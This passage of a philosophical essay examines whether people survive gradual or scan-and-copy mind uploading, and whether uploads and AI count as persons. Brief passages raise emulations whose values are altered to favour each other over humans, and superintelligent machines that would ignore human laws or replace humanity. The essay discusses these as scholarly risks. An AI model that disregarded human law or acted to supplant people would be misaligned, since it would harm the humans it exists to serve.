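Premise 2 is just a repeated application of the rule that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who denies premise 1 has to say that one of the monthly operations kills Dave. If 1 percent seems like a lot, surgeons could replace one neuron at a time, and then losing a single neuron would have to be fatal. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so if that were true, we might all have died already without knowing it.

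A critic might say instead that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies a little each month. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, and it is unclear why this wouldn't be slowly killing us too. Wang rejects the comparison because an ordinary brain absorbs small changes by maintaining and repairing itself, whereas engineers who install chips take over that work from outside. He argues that after enough replacements, any remaining consciousness belongs to an "it" and not to "me".

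Wang's objection must be that silicon cannot take part in the brain's self-regulation. It cannot rest only on the engineers' involvement, because surgeons who graft living neurons into a damaged brain also intervene from outside. If silicon could take part, Wang would need another reason to think that the consciousness had passed to somebody else.

In another argument, Chalmers supposes that Dave stays awake throughout the procedure. Replacing a few neurons does not interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next. If his consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, it forms a single stream from beginning to end, and if it forms a single stream, Dave survives. This argument gives a positive reason to think that he survives, whereas the monthly argument relies on the difficulty of saying when he dies.

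The last step is the most doubtful. Someone who holds that a person is a living organism will deny that a stream of consciousness determines personal identity. Chalmers later became less sure of the step, because it seems conceivable that one subject could replace another partway through a stream.

The philosopher Barry Dainton bases a theory of survival on such streams. To allow for survival through dreamless sleep, he counts a person's states before and after sleep as continuous if they would have belonged to a single stream had the person been conscious in between. As Chalmers reports the theory, it implies that people survive gradual uploading, which preserves the stream or at least the potential for it, but not destructive scan-and-copy uploading, which preserves neither. Chalmers doubts that facts about what would have happened can settle whether someone survives. It seems consistent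 to say that an unbroken stream has one subject but that there would have been two if something had interrupted it.

### Small steps that lead to someone else

The monthly argument resembles an ancient paradox, the sorites. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that even the last grain must be a heap. Chalmers denies that the argument from fading is a sorites argument, because he accepts that there could be intermediate cases and gives a separate reason, Joe's strange ignorance, for thinking that they do not occur. The monthly argument has no such defence, and Chalmers accepts that a critic could resist it as a sorites argument.

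Parfit's "spectra", ranges of cases in which each differs only trivially from the next, show that the smallness of each step is not enough to establish premise 1. In his physical spectrum, scientists replace a larger and larger share of a person's cells, while memories and character stay the same. In his combined spectrum, memories and character change along with the cells, until the person at the far end has nothing distinctive in common with the original. If trivial differences could never add up to a different person, someone could survive being turned into somebody else entirely. Parfit thinks that in the middle of the range, "Is this still the same person?" is an empty question.

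Dave's case is closer to the physical spectrum, since the operations do not change his memories or character. An optimist can therefore reply that his case differs from that of the heap. Everyone agrees that a single grain is not a heap, so the only puzzle is where the heap ends, but whether Dave₁₀₀ is a different person from Dave is the point in dispute. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) makes this reply about a similar range of cases.

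The reply works only for people who have no other reason to think that the two differ. People who believe that survival requires the original biological brain have such a reason. The monthly argument will not change their minds, but it requires them to say either that one tiny replacement kills Dave or that at some stages he is neither clearly alive nor clearly dead.

### Does speed matter?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Replacing 1 percent of them a month means replacing roughly 330 every second.

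| Neurons replaced per second | Time for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,000 days |
| 1 million | About one day |
| 1 billion | 86 seconds |

Chalmers sees no difference in principle between replacing a brain over years and over hours, or between hours and minutes. He admits that at very high speeds, each step would replace such a large piece of the brain that consciousness might not be continuous. But if a person can survive a procedure that takes minutes, it is hard to see why they could not survive one that takes seconds. The limit is instant uploading, where the whole brain is replaced at once. If this case is no different, anyone who accepts that people survive gradual uploading should accept that they survive instant uploading too.

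Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best answer is that the intermediate stages are needed to pass identity along. People commonly take this view of the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. On this view, it remains the same ship even if the work takes only days, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers is wary of applying this to people because the question about the ship seems to be partly about how we choose to use words.

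Wiley and Koene extend the argument from instant uploading to scanning. To make the comparison fair, they assume that every procedure produces the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They also describe a form of instant replacement in which a master switch makes devices like those in nanotransfer all take over at once.

1. Scan-and-copy uploading and instant replacement do not differ in any way that matters to survival.
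2. Instant replacement and gradual replacement do not differ in any such way either.
3. Therefore, scan-and-copy uploading and gradual replacement do not differ in any way that matters to survival.

The case for step 1 is that the two procedures differ only in how far the mind's functions move. Even a device touching a neuron is 10 to 100 microns from it, measured from centre to centre. If moving a function that far is harmless, nobody can say at what distance a person starts to die. Wiley and Koene add up these shifts across the whole brain and get hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Their main point doesn't depend on this total, which means little because each function moves only a short distance.

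They defend step 2 in the same way. If there were a sharp limit on speed, replacing the brain very slightly faster than that limit would kill the person, even though the finished brain would be identical. If survival declined smoothly with speed, two identical brains could contain different proportions of the original person and somebody new. They think it is simpler to conclude that neither speed nor distance matters. On their view, either people survive both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy uploading, or they survive neither, and they favour the view that people survive both.

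### Old parts and new parts

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends people who would accept gradual replacement but refuse a scan. He points out that a perfect duplicate of your future self would not be you if it had no causal connection to you. How a brain came about therefore matters to identity, and he argues that step 2 overlooks an important difference of this kind.

Weber's evidence comes from ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a few worn parts, you get your own car back, but if it throws away every part and assembles the same model from new ones, you get a different car. He attributes this difference to immanent causation rather than to speed itself. In immanent causation, earlier states of a thing cause its later states from within. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled away and somebody put all its matter back in the same arrangement, the result would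 be a replica, because the earlier statue would not have caused the later one from within.

Immanent causation also depends on how a thing acquires new parts. At first, a new part's behavior comes from outside the thing. The part becomes old once it has worked with the others for a while. In Weber's example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become old. If one part changes per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment, and the level of immanent causation is 97 percent. It falls to 85 percent at five parts per unit, 70 percent at ten, and zero if all the parts change at once.

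In gradual replacement, then, a single piece of mental hardware slowly turns from biological to silicon, whereas in instant replacement or scan-and-copy uploading, one piece of hardware ends and another begins. Many theories of identity hold that a person survives as long as the same hardware keeps supporting their mental life. These include the psychological view that Weber considers closest to a standard one, and some biological views. On these theories, Dave survives gradual replacement but dies in the scanner. Someone who thinks Dave is a whole organism could also agree, provided the surgeons leave the rest of his body alive.

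Parfit would not accept the argument, because he thinks relation R matters whatever its cause. The argument also leaves open how fast is too fast, because Weber doesn't say how long a silicon neuron takes to become an old part. If it takes one second, then replacing a billion neurons a second would leave only about one neuron in 86 new at any moment, so an 86-second upload would keep immanent causation at about 99 percent. But if it takes a day, even a one-day upload would end with a brain made entirely of new parts.

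His view also seems to allow the brain to disappear all at once. Surgeons could connect a silicon neuron alongside every biological one and let the two sets share the work for a year. The silicon neurons would then be old parts, and removing all the biological ones in an instant would not break the chain of causes. If so, replacing the brain slowly matters only because it gives the new neurons time to become part of the brain.

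Weber accepts that there must be either a sharp limit or a range of borderline cases somewhere between slow and instant replacement. He replies that cars and trees raise the same problem, and nobody concludes that a car survives the replacement of all its parts at once. It is harder to accept that a person might neither clearly survive nor clearly die. He attributes this to the fact that we imagine our own futures from the inside, where we cannot picture a borderline case of having an experience. But he argues that such a case could occur even if nobody can imagine being in it.

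## Do uploads blur the line between enhanced humans and AI?

Chalmers discusses uploading as part of the larger question of what place humans could have in a world with far more intelligent machines. He sees four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans and machines have little to do with each other, perhaps because one group lives in its own virtual world. Chalmers thinks this would cut people off from progress elsewhere. In inferiority, the two share a world in which humans rank lower. That may be unworkable because the machines would run enormously faster, and it could make human lives much less significant. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

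Integration might start with improvements to the living brain. But Chalmers thinks that to match machines in the long run, people would probably have to replace the biological brain entirely, either gradually or through a scan, and then enhance the result. On this plan, a faithful upload is only an intermediate stage. The resulting being might remember having been human but think more like an artificial intelligence (AI) than like anyone alive today.

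Chalmers also hoped that the first machines to surpass humans would be human-based, meaning extended humans or emulations of humans, though he doubted they would be. Such systems would probably share the basic values of the people they came from, and their faults would at least be familiar. But designers might alter the emulations' values, and emulations might come to care more about each other than about biological humans. Human-based AI did not come first, and today's leading systems learned from large amounts of human writing and other data.

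### Can a person survive a complete redesign?

Suppose engineers overhaul someone's cognitive architecture (the basic organisation of memory, perception and reasoning) one component at a time, until it is wholly different. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to hold that the person survives, provided each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. This goes further than his 100-month argument, in which memory and character stayed the same, because enhancement is meant to change how a person thinks.

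Suppose a person changes in small stages, and each stage keeps 95 percent of the direct psychological links to the original person that the previous stage had. The share left after n stages is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below half at stage 14 and to about 8 percent at stage 50. Yet each stage is strongly connected to the next by Parfit's standard, so there is psychological continuity from the first stage to the last.

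The 95 percent figure is arbitrary, as is the assumption that every link is equally likely to be lost. If a fifth of the links were permanent and only the others were lost at this rate, about 26 percent would remain after 50 stages, and the total would never fall below 20 percent. People who wanted to remain themselves could therefore try to protect certain memories and commitments while changing the rest.

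Ordinary ageing also wears away links. If each stage lasted a year, the original example would describe a seventy-year-old who had kept 8 percent of the links to herself at twenty. Few people would say that the young woman had died. But ageing lasts only as long as a human life, whereas an upload might go through thousands of stages. Ageing also tends to preserve a good deal, such as a person's native language and oldest relationships, which a new architecture might not preserve.

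If continuity is what matters, Chalmers is right, and the person has as much reason to look forward to the fiftieth stage as to the second. The person has less reason to look forward to each later stage if connectedness matters. Parfit counts both. Weir (2024) explains in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that Parfit thinks concern for a future person should diminish as the links grow weaker. A long series of improvements could then end in something close to succession, even though nobody dies at any stage.

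### Five kinds of mind

Uploads are one of several kinds of beings near the border between humans and AI. The table compares five kinds, assuming the technology works. The generic human emulation, level 4 on the 2008 roadmap's scale, is not modeled on any particular person.

| Kind of being | Descends from one particular person? | Psychologically connected to that person? | Can its controllers copy or edit it at will? |
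|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced biological human | Yes | Yes, but less as changes build up | No |
| Gradually replaced human | Yes | Yes | Depends on the hardware |
| Emulation of one individual | Yes, through a scan | Yes | Yes |
| Generic human emulation | No | No | Yes |
| AI trained on human data | No | No | Yes |

An emulation of one person resembles a human in its origin and memories, but other people could do things to it that they can do to an AI. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* points out that it could be copied and run at different speeds, like other software. Gradual replacement might also leave a person open to this. If tiny devices send all the brain's processing to an outside computer, the result is as easy to copy as a scan, but if the new parts stay in the skull and nobody can read their settings, it may be hardly easier to copy than a living brain.

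A generic emulation would be closer to a human in design than today's AI is, but creating one would not help anybody survive, and neither does creating a chatbot. In *Sense of sentience*, the computer scientist Bryson (2025) describes a chatbot as an interface to "an animated version of a giant library of human culture". Millions of people use the same underlying model, adjusted for each of them with a little personal data. The model draws heavily on the work of humanity as a whole, but it does not continue the life of any of the people whose words went into it.

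The division would be less clear if someone could build a person from records, which Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading. The records might include brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and the memories of friends, and he thinks a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from them. An AI trained on the records of one person's life could then come close to being an emulation of that person.

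Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that recording a person's experiences and actions would be enough to reconstruct them. They estimate that a lifetime of recordings would contain less than 200 trillion bits. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, each with its own strength, and an emulation would also require data on which neurons they connect. Chalmers worries that if he had a perfect twin, a reconstruction of him would equally be a reconstruction of the twin, who is somebody else. A defender can reply that it matters whose records the builders used. But if the two sets of records are exactly alike, it is hard to see how choosing one over the other could produce a different person.

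A person might also go from enhanced human to AI without having their brain copied. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss connecting a brain to outside software and storing more and more of the person there, until the brain is no longer essential. They call this "a transition to a posthuman state" rather than brain emulation, and say nobody can yet judge whether it is feasible. If the brain then died, the software would preserve the person's memories and character only to the extent that these had already moved into it. Because the software may also add abilities the brain never had, someone could become much more capable by merging with an AI and still have little of themselves preserved.

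### Survival of people and survival of humanity

The survival of particular people is different from the survival of humanity. A few people might live on as uploads while everyone else died. Humanity also outlives each generation, because children succeed their parents without being the same people. A society of generic emulations might keep human languages, science and customs going even if no one alive today survived.

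Whether that would count as humanity's survival depends on who belongs to humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Sauchelli observes that people who write about threats to humanity seldom explain this in detail. Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Hilary Greaves holds that our successors' evolving into another species would not in itself be a cause for concern. Sauchelli thinks it is difficult to include such descendants without also including the dangerous AI systems that these writers fear.

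Sauchelli suggests that a future species might count as a continuation of us if it has the right biological ancestry and keeps the traits most important to our identity. Uploads might keep those traits, but a biologist would not count a brain scan as ancestry. Whether uploads continue us also depends on what we are. A world populated only by uploads contains none of us if we are human animals, but it might contain some of us if we are minds.

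In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec accepts a much wider idea of descent, presenting intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which will inherit its culture and go far beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson also regards artificial minds as a kind of descendant, and points out that distant generations would probably differ greatly from us even without AI. He thinks it matters more that AI systems obey the law than that they share our values. Chalmers objects that machines far more powerful than humans would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that their own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

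The comparison with children shows that being succeeded is not always a disaster, but it doesn't show that people should welcome being succeeded by AI. Parents usually live alongside their children for decades, and a new generation doesn't normally push the old one aside. Chalmers thinks that replacing all humans would plausibly be bad from our point of view, though there is a case that it would be good overall if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Someone who rejects that measure of value has much less reason to accept replacement.

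The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement even for people who would survive it. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that many of the things people value depend on living a human life, so a being with vastly greater powers might lose them. He also considers uploading a bad bet. If computers cannot be conscious, uploading is death, while a person who declines may still benefit from medicine that extends biological life. This argument is good for the young and healthy, but much weaker for someone who is dying and has no such medicine.

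Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), warns that people who try to merge with AI might end their own lives without realising it, since nobody knows which changes a person can survive. In an earlier paper, which Weir discusses, Corabi and Schneider explain why watching others go first would not settle whether people survive. Chalmers expects that gradual uploading would convince most people that their friends and families had survived, but a replica they could not tell apart from the original would convince them just as well.

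### Would an upload be a person?

Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that no AI can be conscious or have moral status, because software can be copied, reset and rerun exactly, whereas a living organism irreversibly accumulates and forgets experiences. Belrose, who used to research the inner workings of AI, also fears that AI systems with legal rights would soon outnumber humans, because making a new one is as easy as copying a file.

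The argument from copying seems to count against uploads too, since the owner of the computer could pause an upload, restore it from a backup or start a hundred more. Yet Belrose also argues that history matters, because it is what distinguishes a real dollar bill from a perfect forgery. An upload's history is unusual for software, since its memories began in a living person. This could be a reason to group uploads with humans, or one could compare the upload to the forged bill.

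Parfit's scanner poses a problem for the argument from copying because it would make living people copyable too. It would be strange if building one made everyone stop being conscious. Belrose can answer that the problem with AI is that a program fully controls it, whereas no program controls a living brain. But an emulation's program only makes each simulated neuron do what the real one would have done, so the emulation is not obviously less free than the brain it copies.

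Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, also reject personhood for today's AI, but their reasons count less against uploads. They hold that the rights of a natural person require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel both good and bad. They think current artificial neural networks are probably not conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly operate as swarms. An emulation of one individual, with a brain's organisation and a single set of memories, might meet these requirements. It would have a weaker claim if its owner ran it as a thousand short-lived copies.

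Some proposals would treat uploads and AI alike. In *Personhood for digital minds is good*, the blogger Harsimony (2026) proposes giving both legal liability and the right to take part in markets, and leaving voting rights for later. A court could then enforce an upload's contracts without deciding whether the upload was the same person as the original human. But it would have to decide this if the upload claimed the house and savings of the person it remembers being.

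### How much should depend on identity?

All this assumes that it matters a great deal whether a later being is the same person. Chalmers contrasts two views of survival. On the deep view, a version of the further-fact view, survival is a basic fact of its own. He calls this "Edenic" survival, after the Garden of Eden, because people naturally believe they have it. On the deflationary view, Edenic survival does not exist. Earlier and later beings are related in various biological, causal and psychological ways, and none of these relations is decisive.

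If the deflationary view is right, people do not survive a night's sleep in the deep sense either. Uploading lacks the biological connection between going to sleep and waking up. That connection may have some value, but Chalmers thinks the difference is small at most. He also thinks that if people came to care about their uploaded selves as they now care about their biological futures, uploading would be as good as ordinary survival. On his extreme version of the view, only our actual concern distinguishes one relation from another. That version may permit more than he intends, because a person could come to care in the same way about a chatbot trained on their letters, and it is unclear what would make this a mistake.

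Weir thinks the choice between the two views creates a dilemma for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. They say people should want to become posthuman in order to escape death and enjoy a far better life. According to Parfit's arguments, that reason makes sense only if survival is something deep. But transhumanists usually explain how anyone could survive the change by saying that a person is just a pattern of memories and traits. If that is true, Parfit's arguments imply that survival matters much less than people think.

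Transhumanists could keep the pattern view and insist that survival is still very valuable. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and then discovers that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces. This person should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir replies with the example of someone who values amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness, then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. This person could reasonably value amethyst less. Which comparison fits better depends on why people value survival. If they value it because they believe in a deep self, the amethyst comparison fits better.

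The other option is to accept the deep view and rely on gradual replacement. Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon parts would do what neurons do, but that difference matters only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is the point in dispute. Weir also doubts some transhumanists' hope that a superintelligent AI could find the answer. On the deep view, facts about identity don't follow from physical and psychological facts, so more computing power would not reveal them.

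The best reply is to accept the deflationary view and apply it consistently. If nobody survives in the deep sense, heart patients don't survive their operations in that sense either, but they still have good reason to want them. Weir expects many people to have little interest in a successor who merely has their memories and plans, but on the deflationary view, anyone's future self offers only those and a biological connection of uncertain worth.

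This reply does not answer another of Weir's points, which is that people who value psychological links for their own sake should prefer changes that keep as many of them as possible. A faithful upload would keep nearly all of them, whereas becoming superintelligent might destroy most. Anyone who still wants to become superintelligent needs some further reason, perhaps like the reasons parents have for wanting their children to go further than they did.
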